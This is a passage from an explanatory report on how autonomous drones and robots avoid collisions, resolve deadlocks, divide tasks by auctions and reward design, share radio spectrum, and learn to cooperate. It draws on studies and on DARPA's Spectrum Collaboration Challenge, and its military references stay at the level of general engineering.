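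Suppose the same two drones have *α* = 0.5 per second and can change only their speed. At a gap of 100 metres, the margin is 90 metres and the filter allows a closing speed of up to 45 m/s, so they can keep their planned closing speed of 20 m/s. The filter begins to act when the gap falls to 50 metres, where the margin of 40 metres allows exactly 20 m/s. At a gap of 30 metres, it allows a closing speed of only 10 m/s, so each drone must slow to 5 m/s.

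The guarantee holds only if the vehicles can carry out the filter's commands. In this example, each drone must brake at 5 m/s² when the filter first acts. If it could manage only 2 m/s², the designer would have to reduce *α* to 0.2, and the drones would begin to slow at a gap of 110 metres. Heavier and faster vehicles must therefore start slowing earlier and need more empty space around them.

### Deadlock

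The barrier condition guarantees that the two drones in the last example never collide, but it does not guarantee that they reach their destinations. They slow down until they hover face to face, a little over 10 metres apart, and get no further, which is called a deadlock. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses why this happens to robots with control barrier functions. At the edge of the safe region, the pull towards each robot's goal exactly balances the push away from its neighbours.

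Two drones in open air can get out of a deadlock with a small sideways movement. Deadlocks in a larger group are much harder to predict. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) found that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. Engineers therefore often let each robot detect and resolve a deadlock as it develops. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) gives each robot an indicator that determines when to start resolving a deadlock.

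At a doorway or a narrow gap between buildings, vehicles may have no room to pass each other, so one has to wait. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) describes a method that keeps robots on their planned paths and changes only their speeds. Suppose two robots approach at the same speed and are each one body length from a gap that fits only one. The first must travel two lengths to clear the gap in the time the second travels one length to reach it, so the first must go twice as fast. The paper derives the same factor of two for its tightest case.

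A local rule can also settle who waits. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023), drones broadcast their destinations. If two destinations are too close together, the drone with farther to go stops behind the other, and a queue forms without anyone assigning places. This works if all the drones follow the same rule and receive the same messages.

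### What happens in dense traffic

Balázs and colleagues tested their method at drone densities that make simple avoidance difficult. Each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination several times a second. It chose a velocity using a method related to velocity obstacles, and adjusted it to move away from any neighbour that came too close and to bring its speed closer to that of dangerous neighbours. The researchers tuned these rules with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the settings and keeps those that work best.

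In simulation, 100 drones crossed a flat area 275 metres square at up to 8 m/s. They reacted with a one-second delay and could brake at 6 m/s². Each drone had on average a square 27.5 metres wide to itself, barely wider than the 26.6 metres that two drones flying head-on would need to stop. Two drones counted as colliding if they came closer than a set distance. At this density, drones that avoided one another collided about 2,500 times less often than drones that ignored one another, and almost two drones a second reached their destinations. With more space, collisions were even rarer, but fewer drones arrived per second.

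Balázs and colleagues then simulated up to 5,000 drones at the same density. The drones made the same average progress, and each needed no more computing power because it dealt only with nearby traffic. But the 5,000 drones had about 270 times as many collisions as the 100. The researchers call this increase somewhat more than proportional to group size, but each drone had over five times as many collisions in the larger group. A test with 100 drones therefore does not show how high the risk would be for thousands, even at the same density.

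They also flew 100 real drones within a circle of 125 metres' radius. Smaller outdoor trials give a better idea of how delayed position reports affect safety. *Decentralised Deconfliction of Aerial Robots in High Intensity Traffic Structures* describes flights with up to 10 drones, each weighing no more than a kilogram. In the worst case, position reports arrived about half a second late, and the experimenters chose a speed of 2 m/s and a conflict radius of 2.5 metres. Two drones flying head-on at that speed get 2 metres closer in half a second, which is most of the radius. At 10 m/s they would get 10 metres closer, so these results do not apply to fast drones with the same radio equipment. Conflicts were most intense where two streams of traffic merged. A spiral junction reduced them but took longer to fly through.

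### Vehicles that do not cooperate

Shared avoidance assumes that every vehicle makes its part of the course change. If one of the two drones in the ORCA example holds its course and the other makes only its half of the change, they pass about 5 metres apart instead of 10. The second drone can correct for this because it recalculates many times a second and makes half of the remaining change each time. At ten updates a second, it makes about 97% of the full change within half a second. That delay is manageable when the drones are 100 metres apart but may not be at 20 metres, and a neighbour that keeps changing course is harder to avoid than one that flies straight.

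Civil regulators can require cooperation. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration has proposed that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones in some circumstances. Armed forces cannot rely on such a rule, because their aircraft often do not broadcast, to hide from the enemy. Friendly drones then have to avoid these aircraft using their own cameras or radar, or stay out of the airspace reserved for them.

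### Position error and jamming

Even a cooperative drone may report the wrong position. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) points out that such errors matter more for drones than for larger aircraft, because drones fly much closer together. If each of the two drones could be 3 metres from its reported position, a cautious designer would increase the combined radius from 10 to 16 metres. The required change in relative velocity at 100 metres would rise from 2 to 3.2 m/s, and the circle to avoid would have more than two and a half times the area. The effect of a velocity error grows with time, so a sideways error of 0.5 m/s shifts the predicted miss distance by 2.5 metres over the five seconds before the drones meet.

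Jamming makes both kinds of error worse. If it blocks satellite positioning, each drone has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the estimates drift apart. If it blocks the radio link between drones, each has to assume that its neighbours have kept the speed and direction in their last messages. A neighbour that can accelerate at 6 m/s² may be 3 metres from its predicted position after one second of silence and 12 metres after two. In dense traffic, a drone would soon run out of room if it widened its safety radius to cover this error, so it has to slow down, move away from the others or measure their positions directly. Cameras and radar can do this without a message from the neighbour, but fog, buildings and limited range can still prevent them from detecting it.

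Local avoidance removes the need to reach a distant server, but many versions depend on short-range radio and accurate positions, so jamming can still disrupt them.

### When central planning does better

The best direct comparison comes from a European research project that simulated drone deliveries over Vienna. *Metropolis II* (Veytia, Badea and colleagues) compared a central planner that set every path before take-off, a decentralised system in which aircraft avoided one another in flight, and a hybrid of the two. Each was tested with about 1,660 to 8,290 aircraft per scenario, in a cylinder of airspace 8 kilometres wide. A conflict meant that an aircraft's current course would bring it too close to another within 10 seconds, and an intrusion meant that two aircraft actually came within 32 metres horizontally and 25 feet vertically.

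In the busiest scenarios, the decentralised system had about ten times as many conflicts per flight as the central planner, but aircraft resolved so many of these in flight that the two systems had similar numbers of intrusions. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, central planning was no safer even when the simulation contained no random disturbances. The hybrid caused the longest delays but had the fewest intrusions, partly because a ring road kept traffic out of the crowded centre. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of combining the two methods.

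Winds of 1 or 3 knots caused few extra intrusions under the central planner, but a 5-knot wind caused more. The decentralised system's average changed little with wind speed. When the researchers added up to 100 rogue aircraft that ignored every rule, the hybrid again had the fewest extra intrusions, and the other two systems were about equal.

These results suggest that a central plan is not safer simply because it accounts for all the traffic. However, the central planner did spread aircraft more evenly, while those in the decentralised system tended to take the shortest route and crowded into the same streets. A central planner can also decide in advance which aircraft goes first through a bottleneck, which avoids some deadlocks.

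Central planning works best when little will change after take-off. Balázs and colleagues note that the largest drone light shows use more than 5,000 drones on pre-programmed paths, with no avoidance in flight. Replanning in flight is much harder because the time needed to find the best set of paths can grow very quickly with the number of vehicles. The largest group they knew of that flew under live central planning had 20 miniature drones, flown indoors and tracked by a camera system. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026) adds that central methods need an estimate of the whole system's state, which slows their response to local changes.

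When the two methods are combined, a drone that slows down to avoid another arrives later at the next point in its plan. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) warns that these delays can accumulate across a complex network until the plan loses much of its value. It suggests planning with a range of possible arrival times instead of a single one. The plan then tolerates delays better, but each flight reserves its airspace for longer.

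On a battlefield, unlike in a delivery network, central planning is also needed to keep drones out of the path of unguided artillery shells. A shell cannot turn to avoid a drone, and a small drone may not detect the shell in time to avoid it alone. Somebody has to reserve the shell's path before the gun fires and make sure that every nearby drone has received the warning.

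## How can they share out tasks and radio spectrum?

Drones that keep a safe distance from one another can still all go to the same place. If ten identical drones take off together with the same list of ten places to search, and each picks the most valuable place within reach, they all pick the same one, even though that choice would be right for a drone on its own. Choosing at random helps only partly. If the places are equally valuable, each has a 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, chance of getting no drone, so on average three or four go unsearched. To do better, the drones need either an order fixed in advance or some information about one another's choices.

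### A fixed order

The simplest method is to number the drones and rank the tasks. The first drone takes the first task, the second takes the next, and the drones don't have to send any messages. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, describes two weapons that work this way. Britain's Brimstone, a missile more than 20 years old, follows a priority order when fired in a salvo. Russia's V2U drones have wings coloured to show each one's place in the queue, and a drone that sees its predecessor fail takes over its task. But a drone that merely loses sight of its predecessor may also move ahead in the queue, and those behind it follow.

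For example, five drones might each search one of five sites. If the third loses sight of the second in cloud and moves up a place, the fourth and fifth move up too. Two drones then search the second site and nobody searches the fifth, even though all five drones still work.

A fixed order also ignores the drones' positions, so the first drone goes to the first site even if the fourth is already hovering above it.

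### An auction without an auctioneer

In an auction, the drone best placed for a task can win it. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) described the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which needs no auctioneer. Each agent bids for a list of tasks, called a bundle, and the agents compare bids until they agree on who has won each task.

Suppose two drones, Red and Blue, must inspect two sites, P and Q, along a straight road. From west to east, the order is Blue, P, Red, Q. Blue is 2 minutes' flight from P, while Red is 3 minutes from P and 4 minutes from Q. Each site earns 20 points, minus one for every minute before a drone arrives.

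Each drone first builds its bundle by adding the task that would raise its score the most, then the next best. It bids the amount that each task adds to its score, and adds a task only if its bid beats the highest one it has heard of. Red bids 17 for P. It would then have to fly 7 minutes back to Q, arriving 10 minutes after the start, so it bids 10 for Q. Blue would reach P after 2 minutes and Q after 9, so it bids 18 and 11.

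Each drone then sends its neighbours a list showing the highest bid it knows of for each task and which drone made it. The neighbours update their own lists and pass them on, so a bid can reach drones far outside the bidder's radio range.

Red now learns that Blue has outbid it for both sites, and gives them up. Red would have had to withdraw its bid for Q even if that bid had been the highest, because it had assumed that it would visit P first. With an empty bundle, Red can fly straight to Q in 4 minutes, so it bids 16. This beats Blue's bid of 11, so Blue gives up Q. Each drone ends up with one site, and their combined 34 points is the best possible total here.

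The auction can miss the best plan, but under certain conditions it guarantees at least half the best possible value. Suppose each drone has time for only one site. A long-range drone can earn 10 points at a near site or 9.9 at a far one. A short-range drone can earn 9.9 at the near site but cannot reach the far one. The long-range drone wins the near site, so the short-range drone gets nothing and the total is 10 points. Sending the long-range drone to the far site and the short-range drone to the near one would have earned 19.8.

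When each drone takes one task, the auction loses at most half the value of the best plan. The highest bid conflicts with at most two pairings in that plan, one that sends the winning drone to another site and one that sends another drone to the winning drone's site. Neither pairing can be worth more than the winning bid, or it would have been the highest bid. The same reasoning applies to each later bid among the remaining drones and sites, so the best plan is worth at most twice what the auction achieves.

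With longer bundles, the guarantee depends on diminishing marginal gain, meaning that adding one task to a bundle never makes another task worth more. Travel can break this condition, because a drone already flying to one distant site can visit another near it for almost no extra fuel. Ponda, Redding and colleagues (2010), in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, avoided the problem by penalizing each task according to its distance from the drone's starting point, even if the drone would come from somewhere else. In their simulations, this produced assignments as efficient as those based on the actual travel distance.

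Satellites that share out observations have a similar problem, because their scores do not strictly diminish. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) adjusts the bids so that the satellites can still agree.

The guarantee of at least half the best possible score also holds only if the drones score tasks from the same accurate information. If their information differs, they can still agree on who does what, as Choi and colleagues showed, but the plan may be worse.

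Agreement takes time, and Ponda and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of rounds it needs. The limit is the greatest number of radio hops between any two agents, multiplied by either the number of tasks or the total number of places in all the bundles, whichever is larger. Ten drones with 30 tasks, up to three each, and at most four hops between them would need no more than 120 rounds. At ten rounds a second, that would take up to 12 seconds, which is acceptable for a search lasting an hour but too slow for avoiding a collision.

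### When messages go missing

The bundle algorithm needs a connected network, in which a message can pass from any agent to any other, directly or through relays. *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning* (Ponda, Huber and colleagues, 2011) calls this a key assumption. If a hill cuts the network in two, each half runs its own auction. Both may then send a drone to the same site, because neither receives the other's bids. If the two drones come back into radio range near the site, they may not replan in time to avoid a collision.

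In their earlier study, Ponda and colleagues simulated a team of six drones and six ground robots to compare three responses to a split. In the first, every group could bid for every task, even if this led to duplicates. In the second, mission control divided the whole list again at every replanning, giving each task to the nearest suitable agent. In the third, mission control allocated only new tasks this way and each group replanned the tasks it already had, which requires much less communication.

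The last two methods prevent duplicates, but they require mission control to keep up-to-date information about the agents, so they are of little use to a group that has also lost contact with headquarters. With these methods, if a drone crashes while out of contact, its tasks may go undone because no other drone is bidding for them. When someone's life depends on the search, it may be better to risk sending two drones to one site than to risk sending none.

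A network can also stay connected but lose some of its messages. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, simulated four robots visiting ten places on a grid, in 300 different layouts. With perfect communication, allowing each robot up to 12 tasks in its bundle instead of one cut the team's total travel from about 81 steps to 66, because the robots could plan efficient routes through neighbouring places. However, some robots did much more of the work than others, and the last one finished after 34 steps instead of 23.

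When the robots lost a quarter of their messages, the advantage of long bundles disappeared. Total travel rose by about 20%, to roughly 97 steps, with single tasks, and by about 65%, to roughly 108 steps, with bundles of up to 12. Lott and Honary suggest that a robot with a long bundle holds more outdated commitments when it misses a message. Bundles of two tasks now worked best, so a bundle size tuned on a reliable network would have been a poor choice here.

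Lott and Honary found the same shift in a second method but not in a third, where each robot also predicts the whole team's allocation from what it knows. The simulation dropped messages independently at random, but a jammer is more likely to block many messages in a row, which could favour different settings.

### Rewarding each agent for what it adds

Agents can also divide tasks without bidding if each sees where the others are going and switches tasks whenever that would increase its own reward. The resulting division depends on how the designer calculates the reward. In the earlier example of two drones searching for crates, area A holds ten and area B holds four. The designer could split the value of an area equally between the drones that search it, or reward each drone for its marginal contribution.

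| Where the drones go | Group's total | Reward under equal shares | Reward under marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One to A, one to B | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both to B | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Under equal shares, both drones stay in A, as before. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Under marginal contribution, either drone gains 4 points by moving to B, so one moves and the group finds all 14 crates.

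The drones have to take turns. If both leave A at the same moment, they meet in B, where each again adds nothing, and both may go straight back. If only one moves at a time, they are certain to settle in a finite number of moves. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) explains this for a broad class of such problems.

The agents are certain to settle because these are potential games. In a potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its choice, a single number for the whole group changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Each move that benefits an agent therefore raises the number, and since there are finitely many combinations of choices, such moves must eventually stop.

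With marginal contributions, that number is the group's total. Agent *i* receives

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *W*(everyone) − *W*(everyone except *i*)

where *W* is the value that a group achieves. The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so any gain to the agent is an equal gain to the group.

Equal sharing also produces a potential game, but with a different number. The first drone in an area adds the area's full value to this number, and a second adds half that value. The number is 15 when both drones are in A and 14 when they split up, so the drones' moves lead them away from splitting up, which is the better result.

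Marginal contributions do not always lead to the best result either. In the auction example, the long-range drone earns 10 at the near site and would earn 9.9 at the far one, so it stays there at the near site. The short-range drone can add nothing, and the group again earns 10 points out of a possible 19.8.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible value if returns diminish, meaning that an agent adds less when more agents are already at work. If a copy of every drone were added to an equilibrium, each in its place in the best plan, the copies together would add no more than the sum of what each drone would earn by moving there alone, because returns diminish. No drone would earn more by moving than it does now, or it would already have moved. The drones' present rewards add up to no more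 than the group's present total value, so the best plan is worth at most twice that total.

For problems like the crate search, where a second visitor to an area adds nothing, Paccagnan and Marden show that the best possible rewards raise the guarantee from half to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. But this requires every agent to see what all the others are doing. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that if even one agent cannot see another's choice, no reward scheme of this type can guarantee more than half. Rewarding agents for their ordinary marginal contributions still guarantees half as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other, so it is a sensible choice where radio links are unreliable.

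### Why synergy breaks the guarantee

With true synergy, returns increase instead of diminishing, and the guarantee fails. Suppose the two drones also know of a valley with 100 crates, but one can report what it finds there only if the other hovers over the ridge to relay its signal. One drone is in A and the other in B. If either leaves alone for the valley or the ridge, it adds nothing and gives up the 10 or 4 points it has. So neither moves, and the group stays at 14 points out of a possible 100. If the valley held 1,000 crates, 14 points would be 1.4% of the best result, so the group isn't sure to reach any fixed fraction of the best result.

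Vetta's proof does not apply here because the two moves are worth 100 together but nothing separately. An auction has the same problem because neither drone has a reason to bid for its half of the job. A planner who knows about the ridge can list the search and the relay as one task for two drones, but must think of the combination in advance.

In milder cases, an agent can achieve something alone but achieves more alongside others. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) finds that even well-designed rewards give very poor guarantees when returns increase in this way. Singh and Brown prove that the best available guarantee in this setting comes from rewards that ignore the other agents.

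Drones can sometimes achieve more by each going to the most valuable site than by each maximizing its marginal contribution, the amount it adds to the team's total. Suppose one site is worth 10 points to a single drone and another is worth 6, but two drones at the same site achieve three times as much as one. If both are at the lesser site, they earn 18 together, and each contributes 12 because the other would earn only 6 alone. A drone that moved alone to the better site would earn only 10 there, so under marginal contribution both stay. If each simply goes to the site with the higher value, they meet at the better one and earn 30. They need no messages to do this, so jamming cannot stop them. This works when the drones should do the same thing in the same place, but not when one has to search and the other has to relay.

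### Rivals on the same frequencies

Radio channels pose a similar problem, because two transmitters on the same channel can ruin each other's signals. Within one network, a base station can calculate the best allocation if it knows how well each channel works for each user, as *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks* (2021) explains. Networks with different owners usually don't share a base station. Regulators often give each owner exclusive use of a band, which goes unused whenever the owner is not transmitting.

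DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ran from 2016 to 2019, tested whether rival networks could do better by sharing spectrum without a central allocator. Its matches took place in the Colosseum, an emulator with 128 two-antenna radios, according to US Ignite's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Championship Dominates MWC LA Stage*. The emulator reproduced how signals weaken and overlap outdoors. In each match, five teams had ten radios each, and a separate low-speed channel let the networks exchange requests and performance reports.

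*Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), by Embedded Intelligence Research, the company behind the third-placed team, Zylinium, sets out the scoring. The organisers gave each network streams of data to deliver, each with a required speed, a maximum delay and a points value. A team began to earn a stream's points only after meeting the stream's requirements for a set number of seconds in a row. If it missed them for one second, it stopped earning points and the count restarted.

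A second rule made the teams depend on one another. Each team received its own points only in seconds when all five teams were above a set threshold. Otherwise, every team received the weakest team's points.

For example, suppose the threshold is 20 and the teams' own points are 60, 45, 40, 30 and 10. All five receive 10. If the leader gives up a channel, its own points might fall to 50 while the weakest team's rise to 21. Every team is now above the threshold, so the leader receives 50 instead of 10. The teams share an interest while any team is below the threshold, because they can raise their scores only by helping the weakest, but they become rivals again once all are above it.

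As a result, no team could win simply by being greedy, as another competitor wrote in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020). The eventual runner-up, MarmotE, always helped the team that reported the lowest score, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale*. This strategy depends on honest reports, because a network that understated its score could have attracted help it did not need.

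No central allocator coordinated the teams with one another, but GatorWings, the winner, and Zylinium each had an elected leader inside their own network. Zylinium's central software narrowed the options for each radio, and the radio then chose among them.

### The 2019 final

Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019. Each of the first five rounds posed a different problem, such as shrinking bandwidth or a sudden surge in traffic. After each of these rounds, the two lowest-scoring teams played each other, and the loser was eliminated. The remaining five teams played a sixth round, which added older radio systems that were sensitive to interference.

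GatorWings, from the University of Florida, beat MarmotE by one point and won $2 million, according to DARPA (2019). GatorWings used reinforcement learning to choose among the available pockets of spectrum. Hill reports in *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* that GatorWings had twice come close to elimination, while MarmotE had been in the top three throughout the elimination rounds.

The last round removed a reason to avoid interfering with other teams. In the earlier rounds, only five of the remaining teams played in any one match. A team that pushed another below the threshold also lowered its own total and fell behind teams in other matches. In the last round, all five teams played in every match and only their rank counted. If one team's interference reduced every team to the same score, the match was a draw and the interfering team lost nothing.

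Embedded Intelligence Research blames Zylinium's third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive the others would be, but Paul Tilghman, the manager of the Challenge, praised the top three for collaborating skilfully. Both accounts can be true, because a network can leave its rivals just enough spectrum to clear the threshold and take the rest. Without any change to the radios, a small change in how the organisers totalled the scores removed much of the reason to cooperate.

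DARPA concluded that collaborating networks could outperform fixed allocations made by people, but its announcement gives no figure for the improvement. As a baseline, the organisers first ran the last round's radios with 5 MHz assigned to each team, according to RCR Wireless. Equal fixed shares are fairly easy to beat when some teams have more traffic than others, and a planner who knew each team's needs could have set a harder standard.

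The result still matters to armed forces, because units that jam their own side's drones, as in Ukraine, often lack a quick way to tell one another which frequencies they need. The Challenge gave every network a channel for doing this. In battle, an enemy would try to jam that channel or send false requests over it.

### After the Challenge

Embedded Intelligence Research wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet put automated, collaborative spectrum sharing of this kind into real use. The company planned to join further trials on POWDER, a radio test platform. Researchers have since kept training radios to share spectrum, and their results show that a single measure can easily mislead.

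*Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) compares several methods in groups of three agents, using data from the 2.4–2.5 GHz band. Agents trained with a method called M-FOS had about a twentieth as many collisions as those using the simplest method, but used only a sixth as much bandwidth. Some of the improvement came from transmitting less, but they still had less than a third as many collisions per unit of bandwidth used. A group that combined three different learning methods had even fewer collisions than the M-FOS group and used slightly more bandwidth, so agents do not always need identical training to avoid collisions.

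## How can agents learn behaviour that helps one another?

Auctions can miss useful combinations of actions, such as one drone scouting while another relays its reports, unless a planner has thought of them in advance. Agents that learn by trial and error may find these combinations without a planner, when drones trying actions at random happen to do both parts at once. But this is rare, and either part done alone looks like a mistake.

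### What counts as synergy

Let *v*(*S*) be the value that a group of agents *S* achieves by itself. Two separate groups, *S* and *T*, have synergy if

*v*(*S* and *T* together) > *v*(*S*) + *v*(*T*)

Suppose a scout drone can report on 3 sites before a ridge blocks its radio. A relay drone has no camera, so alone it reports on none. With the relay hovering over the ridge, the scout can report on 12 sites, so the synergy is 12 - (3 + 0) = 9 sites. A second scout covering 3 other sites near the base would also raise the total, but only by the 3 sites it could have covered alone.

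Researchers can test for synergy by removing one member at a time. Without the relay the pair loses 9 sites, and without the scout it loses all 12. The two losses, called marginal contributions, add up to 21, which is more than the pair's total of 12. With two agents, the sum can exceed the total only if there is synergy.

Removing one member at a time can be misleading in a larger group. If a spare relay hovers beside the first, removing just one of them loses no sites, so each looks useless, but removing both would lose 9 sites. A full test has to try every combination of members. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups, and 20 can form more than a million.

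A smaller group may also do worse simply because it has fewer cameras. Replacing members instead of removing them keeps the group the same size. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, used replacement in a simulated game of tag at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. They trained three pursuers and one evader together, then replaced the trained pursuers with scripted ones that ignore their teammates. A "chaser" heads for the evader's current position, and an "interceptor" heads for the nearest point where it can meet the evader.

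| Pursuers | Contacts with the evader in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Three chasers | 144 |
| Two chasers, one interceptor | 907 |
| One chaser, two interceptors | 1,109 |
| Three interceptors | 1,377 |
| Three trained pursuers | 99,700 |

The trained trio made about 72 times as many contacts as the best scripted one. Coordination may explain only part of this, because the trained pursuers had practised against the same evader and the scripted ones had not. The experiment also replaced all three pursuers at once. Replacing just one trained pursuer with an equally skilled one that ignored its teammates would test coordination better.

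Both mixed teams of scripted agents made more contacts than the roughly 555 and 966 expected if each chaser and interceptor had contributed a third of what three of its kind achieved. A chaser may have driven the evader into an interceptor's path without being scripted to help, so a group can outperform the sum of its parts even when its members do not coordinate.

### Looking for synergy in the record

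Another kind of test examines a record of what the agents did, without removing any of them. Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, divides the information that the agents' behaviour gives about an outcome into information that comes from one agent alone, redundant information that several agents each provide, and synergistic information that appears only when the agents are considered together.

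For example, suppose two drones meet at a gap and each tosses a coin to choose the north or south side. They collide if they choose the same side. Knowing one drone's choice leaves the chance of a collision at 50%, but knowing both choices reveals whether they will collide. All the information about the collision is therefore synergistic, yet the drones gain nothing from it. A measure of synergy can detect that the agents' actions jointly affect the outcome, but it cannot show that the agents achieve more together than separately.

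In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl applied these measures to groups of ten language-model agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. They were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly at this game because some have to react differently from others. If the target is 250 and all ten guess 20, the total is too low. If all ten then add 10, the total is too high, and if all ten then subtract 10, they are back where they started.

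Riedl used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to run 200 groups of agents under each of three sets of instructions. One set gave only the rules, another gave each agent a persona, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Statistical tests on the pooled groups found synergy under all three. But on one measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on the pooling.

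The instruction to think about others made the groups steadier and their members' roles more distinct, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only together, which Riedl interprets to mean that groups need both a common aim and different roles. The study did not test whether ten agents do better than one. In trials with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, which would leave a group of 15 with little more than a third of the odds of a group of 3.

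These measures are hard to apply to a swarm. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) notes that the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources, so researchers usually examine pairs or triples and miss synergy that arises only in larger groups.

Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy is efficient but fragile, because losing a single member can destroy it, while redundancy is robust. A spare relay adds nothing while both relays survive, so agents trained in a simulation that never destroys drones have no reason to learn to keep one. The highest-scoring team in such a simulation may be the most vulnerable to losing a drone.

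### How a team learns

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual model of a learning team. Each agent observes only part of the situation and chooses actions based on its own history of observations and actions. All agents receive the same reward, which depends on the true situation and on all the agents' actions.

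Many methods build on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much each action is worth. After taking an action and receiving a reward *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the result:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

The learning rate, *α*, lies between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a drone that estimates flying north to be worth 4 points and then receives 10 raises its estimate to 4.6. When an action also affects later rewards, the drone adds an estimate of those to *r*, usually giving distant rewards less weight. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, because it cannot otherwise discover that an estimate is too low. When there are too many situations to list, a neural network calculates the estimates.

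Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the training program can use everything in the simulation, including the position of every drone and whatever they are searching for, to judge how good an action was. But the policy it trains takes only the drone's own observations as input, so the drone can later run the policy without that extra information. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Drones can still use the policy if the radio link between them fails, although they may perform worse if their training assumed a working link.

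### Why learning together is hard

While one agent learns, its partners are learning too, so its past results reflect partner behaviour that has since changed. Suppose a drone learns that the eastern route is clear because its partner always goes west. If the partner then starts trying the eastern route, the first drone's estimate is wrong, even though the terrain has not changed. Rashid and colleagues point out that agents that learn separately with Q-learning are not guaranteed in general to settle on any fixed behaviour, although this simple method often does surprisingly well in practice.

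A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agents contributed to it. If ten drones together find 14 crates, each receives 14 points, even one that just flew in circles. That drone may learn to keep circling, while one that searched well when the others did badly may learn to stop searching that way.

The number of joint actions also multiplies. Ten drones with five actions each have about 9.8 million combinations at every step, and 20 drones have about 95 trillion, which is too many for a program to try them all.

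*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) examines teams that choose their policies in advance, after which each member acts on its own observations for a limited number of steps. It shows that even for two agents, no algorithm can find the best policies in every case within polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time for a single controller that sees the whole situation.

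A policy has to specify an action for every possible series of observations, which helps explain why the problem is so large. If a drone makes five decisions and can observe one of two things between one decision and the next, it may face 31 different histories. With two actions to choose from each time, it has 2<sup>31</sup>, or about 2 billion, possible policies, and two such drones have about 4.6 billion billion pairs of policies. With ten decisions, the number of policies for a single drone has more than 300 digits.

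The proof still holds when the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole situation. The difficulty comes from no single agent knowing all of it. Bernstein and colleagues note that the known practical algorithms rely on extra assumptions, such as agents sharing their information at every step. Jamming breaks that assumption by cutting off messages, so it can also make the planning problem harder.

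This result concerns the best possible policies in the worst cases. Agents may still learn good policies for the problems that armies actually have, but the result means there is usually no proof that they could not work together much better.

### The climbing game

Even two agents with three actions each can fail to find the best result. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game. Suppose two survey drones each choose a tight, medium or wide flight pattern, and both receive the points shown in the table for that pair of choices. Some pairs work well together, while others make the drones collide.

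| | Second drone flies tight | Second drone flies medium | Second drone flies wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First drone flies tight** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First drone flies medium** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First drone flies wide** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The drones score highest when both fly tight. But early in learning, each drone chooses more or less at random, so the first drone averages −6.3 points when it flies tight, −5.7 when it flies medium and 1.7 when it flies wide. The second drone's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore start flying wide, and score 5.

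In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the learners did not stay there. While the second drone flies wide, the first can bring the total to 6 by switching to medium. The second can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. The learners can take these steps because each requires only one drone to change.

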